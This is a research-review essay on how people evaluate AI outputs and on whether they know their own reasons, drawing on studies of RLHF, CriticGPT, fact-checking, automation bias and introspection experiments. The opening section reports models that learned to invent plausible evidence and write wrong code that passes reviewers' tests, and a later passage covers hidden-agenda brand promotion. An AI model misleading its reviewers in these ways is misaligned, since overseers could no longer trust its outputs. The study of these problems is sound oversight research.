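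Changes in the outputs may explain why the reviewers did worse. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which a reviewer could notice without knowing the passage. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

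The programming result is the less certain of the two because it comes from ten students and was barely significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues note that their payment scheme discouraged reviewers from choosing 50%, so the confidence ratings are not true probabilities.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training would have this effect. They examined the code for the question-answering task and found that neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an argument, so it could reward only how right the argument sounded, not whether it was correct. The model being trained received the passage, but cut so short that 86–88% of questions had become unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

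They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as the reward increased. To see how much the full passages mattered, they kept the newer model and cut the passages again. The model learned almost nothing, but its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but other changes must also have helped prevent the original drop in accuracy.

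Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in related work hadn't seen the whole story either. But developers wouldn't normally train a model on questions it has no means of answering, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. The criticism of the programming part is milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

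Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, and their criticism mostly doesn't affect its results. Reviewers with three minutes and access to the passage approved up to 70% of the model's wrong arguments. That finding stands regardless of how the model came to write them. A developer who gives annotators long documents and little time could see similar results with any fluent model, including one that wasn't trained to please them.

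### Researching an answer after seeing it

Chanda's physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, but reviewers usually see the AI's answer first and may then look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) starts from an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that ordinary people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

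Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% alone. If a model is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of those she doesn't know, she can score 82% by copying it on those. That is higher than the model's score, even if she notices none of its errors. On questions where she knows none of the answers, this strategy only gives her the model's score.

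Their reanalysis of Bowman's transcripts fits this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This doesn't prove the explanation, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. On questions about long stories, conversation length made no difference. A five-minute limit prevented people from reading those stories in full, so they were unlikely to know the answers themselves.

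Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. A second group, who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK spent several weeks answering 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

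Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the participants' research produced results no better than copying its answers. The list may have wasted people's time. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answers rose even when the answers were wrong, though it rose more when they were right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

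This reasoning is reasonable in a single case. Suppose 75% of the answers are right, and research exposes half of the wrong ones but never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence from 75% to about 86%. But if she finds one, she should become almost certain that the answer is wrong, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall a long way. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence as the logarithm of the odds, and on that measure the average for wrong answers should never rise if a person correctly judges how informative her research is. The participants evidently gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or found material that seemed to support the wrong answer.

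Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But every participant saw the AI's answer before doing any research. Without a comparison group who researched the same questions before seeing the answer, the experiment can't show that seeing it caused the mistakes. Non-experts reading about surgery or the law of evidence might have reached the same wrong conclusions without the AI's answer. There were also only 12 wrong answers, and these may have been on unusually misleading topics.

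### Letting an AI look for the errors

If reviewers lack the knowledge or patience to find an error, another AI model might point it out. OpenAI tested this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but didn't always enforce this.

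Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, even though the selection had made the bugs harder for AI critics. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poorer performance mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular programming library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

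CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems it raised, because they generated several critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Raising k involves the same tradeoff as lowering a reviewer's threshold for reporting an alteration.

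When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This suggests that it is useful to have the AI find possible bugs and a person check them. But this helps mainly with bugs the AI has already noticed, and a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to find a bug may also struggle to recognise a false report of one.

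The planted bugs give a clear measure of success, but they differ from natural errors. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than bugs an earlier reviewer had already spotted. People preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with natural errors, compared with over 80% for planted bugs. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated as flawless.

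In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users. People working alone with a search engine took a little over two minutes per sentence, and 75.1% of their verdicts were right. The majority verdict was right for 80.6% of sentences. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7% overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

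Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict on most sentences and sent only those 280 to people, which brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. They also tested ten kinds of AI help. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and reasoning. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences where its verdict would have been right and no worse on those where it would have been wrong. With this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people's accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose to about 85%.

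The evidence stopped helping people as they became better at fact-checking, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse at it. A developer who tests an assistant on new reviewers may therefore misjudge its effect on the same people a few months later.

Showing people an AI verdict can still help them if it comes from a different model than the one that gave the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

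The two results are compatible because Jain's participants saw an AI's verdicts on the sentences where it was least reliable, while the physicians saw a second opinion from models that hadn't given the advice. A second opinion is useful only if the other models don't make the same mistakes. Studies with planted errors may overstate how well it works, since several models are less likely to share an error that a researcher invented.

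*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives some idea of how far models' mistakes overlap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading language models and two commercial tools review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The La Paz answer that leaves out the longer cooking time has the same kind of error, which a reviewer can't find by checking each sentence.

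Litvak didn't count false alarms, and combining reports from several systems also combines their false alarms. No human reviewers took part, so the benchmark doesn't show how people would have done on the same papers.

### Rare errors and limited time

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer would meet when checking a good AI system. Half of the ChatGPT recommendations were flawed for the physicians who received planted errors, and a quarter of GPT-4's answers were wrong in Recchia's main experiment. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the errors were natural and much rarer. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI model, and the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, the researchers concluded that adopting the AI's mistake had made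 the pathologist's reading worse.

A tenth is low compared with the other studies, which suggests that rare errors don't always make people careless. These pathologists were specialists looking at the tissue itself, so they could check each prediction against evidence they knew how to read. The trial doesn't show whether they would have resisted a larger share of the errors had errors been common.

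Even experts sometimes abandon a correct judgment to agree with wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of these changes were from right to wrong. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice.

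Time pressure left that 7% unchanged but made the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed wrong advice. More time won't necessarily help. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on a program and still missed bugs because they didn't know the library, and Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers during their 20 minutes. Extra time helps most when reviewers know what a fault would look like and only need to find it.

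Finding each error also takes longer as errors become rarer. If one output in 44 is wrong, as in the lung trial, and each check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer will work nearly 15 hours for each error she finds, even if she never misses one. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often rely on AI too much because they weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. A reviewer who skims may therefore be using her own time reasonably, even though the developer needs her to find the one error that matters.

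False alarms are a further problem, and automated checks produce them too. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models could detect outputs with a hidden agenda, such as a cooking assistant recommending a brand without disclosing that the company pays for it. They found that when such outputs are rare, the automated judges either produce more false alarms than auditors can handle or miss many real cases, unless their false-alarm rate is extremely low. Simpler classifiers often failed when the same manipulation appeared in a new context.

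People checked a sample of the test material and largely agreed on which responses contained the manipulation. But the researchers had made the manipulation obvious, and the checkers knew what to look for. If an assistant always recommended the same brand of pan in its recipes, an ordinary reviewer might need to read hundreds of them before noticing, because each recipe would work and the pan would be good.

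## Comparisons of stated reasons with measured influences

A reviewer who approves a wrong answer because its argument sounds consistent will probably say she found it correct. Researchers test such a reason by comparing it with what actually influenced her. They measure those influences by varying features of the material or by estimating each feature's effect from many of her judgments. In these studies, people have been quite accurate about how they weighed features listed for them, but have missed influences that nobody had pointed out, such as an item's position.

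### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly.

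Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, by relying on common theories about its causes. Under those theories, the quality of a pair of stockings is a more likely reason for choosing it than its position. People's explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit. Someone who says she ran because it was raining is probably right, but a stranger watching her would have given the same explanation.

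If people could observe their own reasons directly, they should identify them better than outsiders who know only the situation. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people generally do no better than outsiders. But a match between people's explanations and outsiders' guesses is hard to interpret, especially if researchers compare only group averages. Suppose half of a group choose by price and half by colour, and each person knows which she used. An outsider who guesses that each person weighs price and colour equally will match the group's average report but be wrong about every member.

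### What the shoppers could have known

Many of the shoppers who denied that position had mattered may have been right. Suppose that out of 100 shoppers, 10 chose the pair on the far left, 20 and 30 chose the middle pairs, and 40 chose the pair on the far right. If position had no effect, about 25 shoppers would have chosen each pair. Changing just 20 people's choices would account for the whole difference, and the other 80 could truthfully say that position had not changed theirs. No shopper could have discovered the effect alone, because each saw the stockings in only one arrangement. The researchers found it by adding up many people's choices.

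The shoppers would not have learned to expect the effect from everyday experience either. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites experiments with highlighter pens, chairs, chewing gum and pictures in which people favoured the middle item instead.

A shopper who praised the quality of her pair may have described her thinking correctly, even though she was wrong about the stockings, which were all the same. Perhaps the last pair she touched seemed smoother, and she chose it for that reason without knowing why it seemed so. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the experiment, relies on a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics expected people to introspect the causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that sceptics confused introspection with reasoning and with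 looking back on a decision.

This defence makes the shopper seem less foolish, but it doesn't help a developer much. Suppose a reviewer tends to prefer whichever response is on the right because its position makes it seem clearer to her. Her explanation that "it was clearer" would be honest, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that the screen layout was affecting the preference labels.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued more generally that people can accurately report information they are attending to as they work on a task, because they only have to put it into words. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say "six fours are twenty-four" as she works, and can recall many of the steps a moment later. Reports become less reliable as time passes, or when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to. Questions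 about causes are also risky, because the person may have to infer the answer, and having to explain herself may change how she thinks. The shoppers probably never thought about position, and the researchers asked them for a cause, so on this account their answers should have been poor.

In 2002 Wilson accepted that the claims of 1977 had gone too far. It remains true that people can overlook a real influence on their choices and sincerely deny it, and that a plausible explanation is not evidence that they observed what caused the choice. The experiment doesn't show that people know as little about their choices as a stranger does. To test that, researchers have to measure how individuals choose and compare each person's report with an outsider's guess about the same person.

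### Weights that people report and weights that their choices reveal

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 people to make 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, shown in a table. In two studies, the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

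Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers separately estimated from the choices how much weight each participant had given each attribute. For each person, they calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets follow exactly the same pattern, and a correlation of about 0 means they are unrelated.

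The estimates of participants' weights had to allow for shortcuts in how people choose. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weights each attribute by its importance and adds up the results, but this described only 40% of the participants. Others, for example, chose by a single attribute or gave equal weight to every attribute they considered. A researcher who assumes the wrong method may conclude that a participant misreported her weights when she described them correctly.

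To test whether participants knew more than an outsider could work out, Morris and colleagues paired some of them with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
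| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who described their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have produced a fully correct description of the method 17% of the time. A correlation doesn't show whether someone reports all her weights too high or too low, but the sizes of the participants' reported weights were also fairly accurate. On a scale from −1 to 1, their reported weights differed from the estimates by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

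Participants were more accurate than the observers, even though the observers could study all 100 choices and had money at stake. So participants must have known something about their choices that was hard to work out from the choices themselves. Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, but concede that participants might have used other private knowledge, such as remembering that they had always hated small homes. If they had relied on such knowledge, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they weren't.

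Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. The senior academics were further off than the graduate students, predicting 0.32 on average. *Telling More Than We Can Know* may have made psychologists too pessimistic about people's accounts of this kind of choice.

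People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted it, including people's ratings of how well they understand themselves. A developer therefore couldn't identify the reviewers with the best self-knowledge by asking them to rate themselves.

The task was also much easier to introspect on than reviewing AI responses. The tables named every attribute that could matter, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. AI responses don't come with labels for attributes such as length and how confident they sound. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that are less explicit.

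They also didn't ask about influences outside the table, such as which home appeared on the left. A participant could have strongly favoured the home on the left and still received a perfect score for self-knowledge. The high correlations are therefore compatible with the result of the stocking experiment. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models reached correlations similar to people's after researchers trained them to report how much weight they gave each attribute, but that result also concerns only attributes the researchers had named.

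### An invented reviewer

As an example of such a comparison, suppose a reviewer compares the two AI responses in each of 200 pairs. The more accurate response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Afterwards, she says that accuracy counted most and length very little.

| | Pairs | Picked the more accurate response | Picked the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate response is longer | 100 | 90 | 90 |
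| More accurate response is shorter | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All pairs | 200 | 130 | 150 |

A logistic regression estimates how much each feature contributes to her choices. It uses the same function σ as a reward model. If a is the weight of accuracy and l the weight of length, she picks a response that is both more accurate and longer with probability σ(a + l), and picks a longer but less accurate one with probability σ(l − a). Her choices put these probabilities at 90% and 60%, so

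a + l = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20

l − a = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

which gives a ≈ 0.90 and l ≈ 1.30. Length had the larger weight, contrary to what she said.

A researcher should check several things before calling the reviewer's report false, including whether chance could explain her choices. The result depends on the 100 pairs in which accuracy and length conflicted, and she picked the longer response in 60 of them. A reviewer who gave both features equal weight would pick the longer response at least 60 times in about 3% of such experiments. With only 20 conflicting pairs, that reviewer would pick it at least 12 times, the same proportion, in about a quarter of experiments.

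The weights also depend on how much the responses differed. If the less accurate response always contained one wrong date and the longer one always had 200 extra words, the regression shows that 200 extra words affected her more than one wrong date. If the effects are proportional to these differences, two wrong dates would have a weight of 1.80 and 100 extra words a weight of 0.65. She may have had larger errors in mind when she said that accuracy counted most.

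Longer responses may have contained more useful detail, which the reviewer noticed and valued. If the researcher leaves detail out of the regression, the weight on length will include the influence of detail. The researcher could separate the two by lengthening some responses with new facts and others with repetition.

Even if padding alone sways a reviewer, she may be right about what she was trying to do. Perhaps she always chose the response that seemed more accurate to her, without realizing that its length made it seem so.

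### What raters reward in AI responses

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for these patterns in PRISM, one of the two feedback datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Before using the models, they rated how important various qualities of a response were to them, including whether it was factual and informative, creative, safe or helpful. They rated helpfulness and factuality highest, at about 90 out of 100. The questionnaire had no item about length.

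Of the 12 text features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with participants' ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The same increase was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 points higher for lists and headings, and 2.1 points lower for language typical of refusals and disclaimers.

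Nobody had asked participants about length, so these figures aren't evidence that they misreported anything. Half of the responses had fewer than about 57 words, so a longer one may often have been a real answer instead of a brief remark, and the figures don't show that people like padding. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.8 points.

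Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality a high priority also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality by a feature of the text, and found almost no relationship. But some of these features were very crude. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. This count is the same whether a date is correct or wrong, so a person who cares about facts has no reason to reward a higher one.

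The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities through other participants' opinions of the models. People who prioritized creativity, for instance, should prefer models that others found creative. Across the seven qualities, this relationship was clearly positive. It disappeared when each priority was matched with the wrong quality, so it wasn't just a result of some models being better at everything. The stated priorities therefore contained information about what people rewarded, which a researcher who relied on the text features alone would have missed.

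After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of the best response. These ratings were only weakly related to measured differences between the responses, including length, but strongly related to how highly participants rated the chosen response on the same quality. For example, someone who said she chose a response for its factuality usually also rated it as factual. Participants may have accurately reported the impressions that guided them. But they gave both ratings together after the conversation, so they may have been keeping their answers consistent.

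Participants also perceived longer responses as somewhat more factual and informative, like the invented reviewer who is swayed by length because it makes responses look accurate. A developer who collects such reasons learns what impressions a response made, but not what in the text created them.

Reviewers' specific comments about length revealed more about its influence on their ratings than their stated general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The software that searched the feedback for such requests found only about a fifth of them, so the true relationship may be stronger or weaker than the estimate. Still, developers who want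 to know how much reviewers care about length would learn more by asking about length than about general priorities.

People's comments and stated priorities barely helped to predict their choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities produced no detectable gain. A more flexible model that used no personal information was 1.11 points more accurate than the original.

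PRISM has too few choices per person to test individual self-knowledge the way Morris and colleagues did. Its participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.02 on average. With measurements this noisy, reported and estimated weights would correlate at about 0.2 even if everyone reported their true weights perfectly. A weak correlation in data like these is therefore poor evidence that people don't know their own reasons.

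Computer searches can suggest influences that nobody thought to ask about. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), software generated descriptions of responses in HH-RLHF, the collection that Wu used, and a model estimated how well each description predicted the preference labels. Educational content and a structure with clear, distinct sections were among the strongest predictors. These are also only associations, and well-organised responses may be better in other ways.

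In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether the assertiveness of a response affects how well people find its errors. They instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who looked for errors. The researchers also checked a sample of responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more.

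Confident wording thus seems to have affected people's judgment of whether a response was true. The researchers acknowledge that they were not entirely impartial judges, and they used models that are now old. They also didn't ask the crowdworkers whether the tone had influenced them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would falsely deny this hidden influence.

Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some responses written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. The crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then find errors to match it. A reviewer who says she rejected a response because of a factual error may therefore have decided to reject it before she saw any error.

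Some crowdworkers rated the overall quality of responses, and others marked the errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The raters may care little about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors. A reviewer who says that accuracy matters most to her can be sincere and still give high ratings to wrong answers that she didn't check.

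### Raters who disagree with themselves

A reviewer whose judgment of the same response changes from day to day may have no settled preference for her reasons to describe. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They had selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportions don't show how common either problem is.

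Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, when the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of comparisons. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. This helps to explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency instead of cancelling out. But part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the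 same number of annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the share that flips under random removal. The changed verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the conflicts. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and type of content. But someone can pass an attention check and still lose concentration when reading a dull greeting.

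None of this proves that people gave false reasons. One annotator rated a neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. She may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second, and if she had said so, both explanations could have been true. A perfectly consistent reviewer could still give false reasons if she always picked the longer response for its length but said she picked it for its accuracy.

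The format of the task can also change a person's verdict. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), 33 graduate students rated AI responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses in pairs. A student's ratings implied the same verdict as their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Two different students making direct choices agreed about as often (59%). Most of the conflicts within a student's own answers involved expressing no preference in one of the formats. Students switched from clearly favouring one response to clearly favouring the other only 12% of the time.

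People's written explanations also change with the format. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who ranked two responses wrote longer explanations of how they differed, such as one sounding less natural. Annotators who rated responses individually often just wrote that a response had followed the instruction. A researcher who compares reasons from a rating task with choices from a ranking task may therefore find a mismatch caused by the format rather than by poor self-knowledge.

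A developer could examine an inconsistent reviewer's reasons by showing her the same pair of responses twice, some weeks apart, and asking her to explain her choice each time. If she first prefers one response because it is thorough and later prefers the other because it is concise, her reasons may reflect a real change in what she wanted. But if she switches responses and says both times that she chose the more accurate one, she must have been wrong at least once, and something other than the responses' accuracy must have changed her mind.

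## The guided interview that raised detection of swaps

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund card trick, but for one swapped choice per person they held a long guided interview about the choice before showing the participant the wrong photograph. Participants detected 80% of those swaps, compared with a third when they were simply asked for their reasons. The result bears much more on whether people can remember a face than on whether they know why they picked it.

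### From "why" to "how"

The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the elicitation interview at the end of the 1970s to study how people learn and solve problems. According to Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, researchers at the time mostly measured speed and success, but he wanted to know which steps a person took. Petitmengin later adapted the technique for cognitive science, and practitioners now call her version micro-phenomenology.

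Petitmengin and colleagues accept that people invent reasons, and that someone who has to explain a decision will often justify it instead, perhaps to look good or to settle an inner conflict. Even a person who knows her criteria has usually not noticed how she applied them. For example, she may know that she picked her shoes for comfort, but not that she first imagined how her feet would feel after an hour's walk. Practitioners of the guided interview believe that she can recover such steps with help.

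The interviewer first asks the interviewee to choose a single event with a definite time and place. A reviewer would describe how she compared the two La Paz responses this morning, rather than how she generally compares responses. If she starts to say that she usually checks the facts first, the interviewer brings her back to this morning.

The interviewer then helps the interviewee relive the moment by asking what she could see, hear and feel just as it began. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* (Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues, 2022) compares this to looking for lost keys by thinking back to where you last had them. Petitmengin and colleagues give the example of the first thought you had on waking today. You made no effort to memorise it, but it may come back if you imagine yourself in bed again.

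The interviewer watches for signs that the participant is reliving the event and not just talking about it. Her speech slows, she looks away into space, and she may switch to the present tense. These signs probably show that she is concentrating on something in her mind. They don't guarantee that she is remembering, because a person making up a scene may also slow down and stare into space.

Once the participant seems absorbed, the interviewer directs her attention from what she chose to how she chose it. In the face experiment, interviewers asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "how did you know that you had made your choice?" These questions refer to a moment without suggesting what happened in it. If a participant said she had looked at the face on the right, the interviewer asked what she had looked at first and how she had gone about it. Interviewers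 never asked why, because practitioners think "why" leads people to theorise about themselves.

The interviewer and the participant go over the same few seconds several times, in finer detail each time. In the version Heimann and colleagues describe, the interviewer also repeats the participant's words back to her so that she can correct them. They interviewed one researcher about how she had searched her memory for a successful interview and a difficult one. The search had taken about 40 seconds, and the interview about it took three and a half hours.

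At first she described the successful interview as one she had later used in a presentation. When the interviewer returned to this point, she thought the presentation had probably occurred to her only after she had chosen, as an extra justification. A developer would value corrections like this from reviewers, but she wasn't sure of hers, and nobody had an independent record of her thoughts to check it against.

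### The card trick with an interview

Petitmengin and colleagues recruited 30 management and engineering students and used the photographs from the Lund group's 2006 experiment. They kept the original pattern of 15 choices, six explanations and three swaps, with no time limit.

On two of the three swap trials, the experimenter handed over the photograph about two seconds after the choice, asked the student to look at it carefully and asked why they had chosen it. On the other, the student received the card face down and turned it over only after an interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The students didn't know which choice would lead to an interview, and the researchers varied whether the interview came with the first, second or third swap.

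If a student showed clear signs of noticing a wrong photograph on seeing it, the researchers counted an immediate detection and ended the session. At the end, they asked the other students general questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They then explained the trick and asked these students which photographs they thought had been swapped, first from memory and then with the photographs in front of them.

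The researchers sorted these retrospective detections into four levels. At the top level, students said around the time of the revelation that a particular photograph had seemed wrong, and clearly identified it. At the second level, students said they had noticed something but could identify the photograph only by looking through the set. The two lowest levels include students who said they had noticed nothing but still picked out the right photograph, sometimes along with wrong ones.

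| | After an interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 25 | 48 |
| Detected immediately | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Top level of retrospective detection | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Lower levels of retrospective detection | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Never detected | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |
| Detected in any way | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

The interview increased immediate detections and the top level of retrospective ones, but it made no difference to the lower levels, where lucky guesses are most likely.

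The paper's description of its method lists 24 interviews and 46 other swaps, but elsewhere the totals are 25 and 48. If 24 is right, the 20 detections raise the detection rate only slightly, from 80% to 83%.

Neither number matches the 30 students, probably because sessions ended after an immediate detection. Five students ended theirs by objecting to a swap that came with the usual question, and most or all of them must have left before their interview. Students who objected after an interview also missed the remaining swaps. Both conditions therefore lost some of the people who were best at noticing swaps as the session continued.

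Comparing only each student's first swap avoids this problem, because nobody had left yet. Nine students had the guided interview at that point, and eight of them detected the swap immediately or later. Of the 21 students who answered the usual question, nine detected it immediately or later. If the researchers allocated students to these groups at random, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Three students in each group detected the swap immediately.

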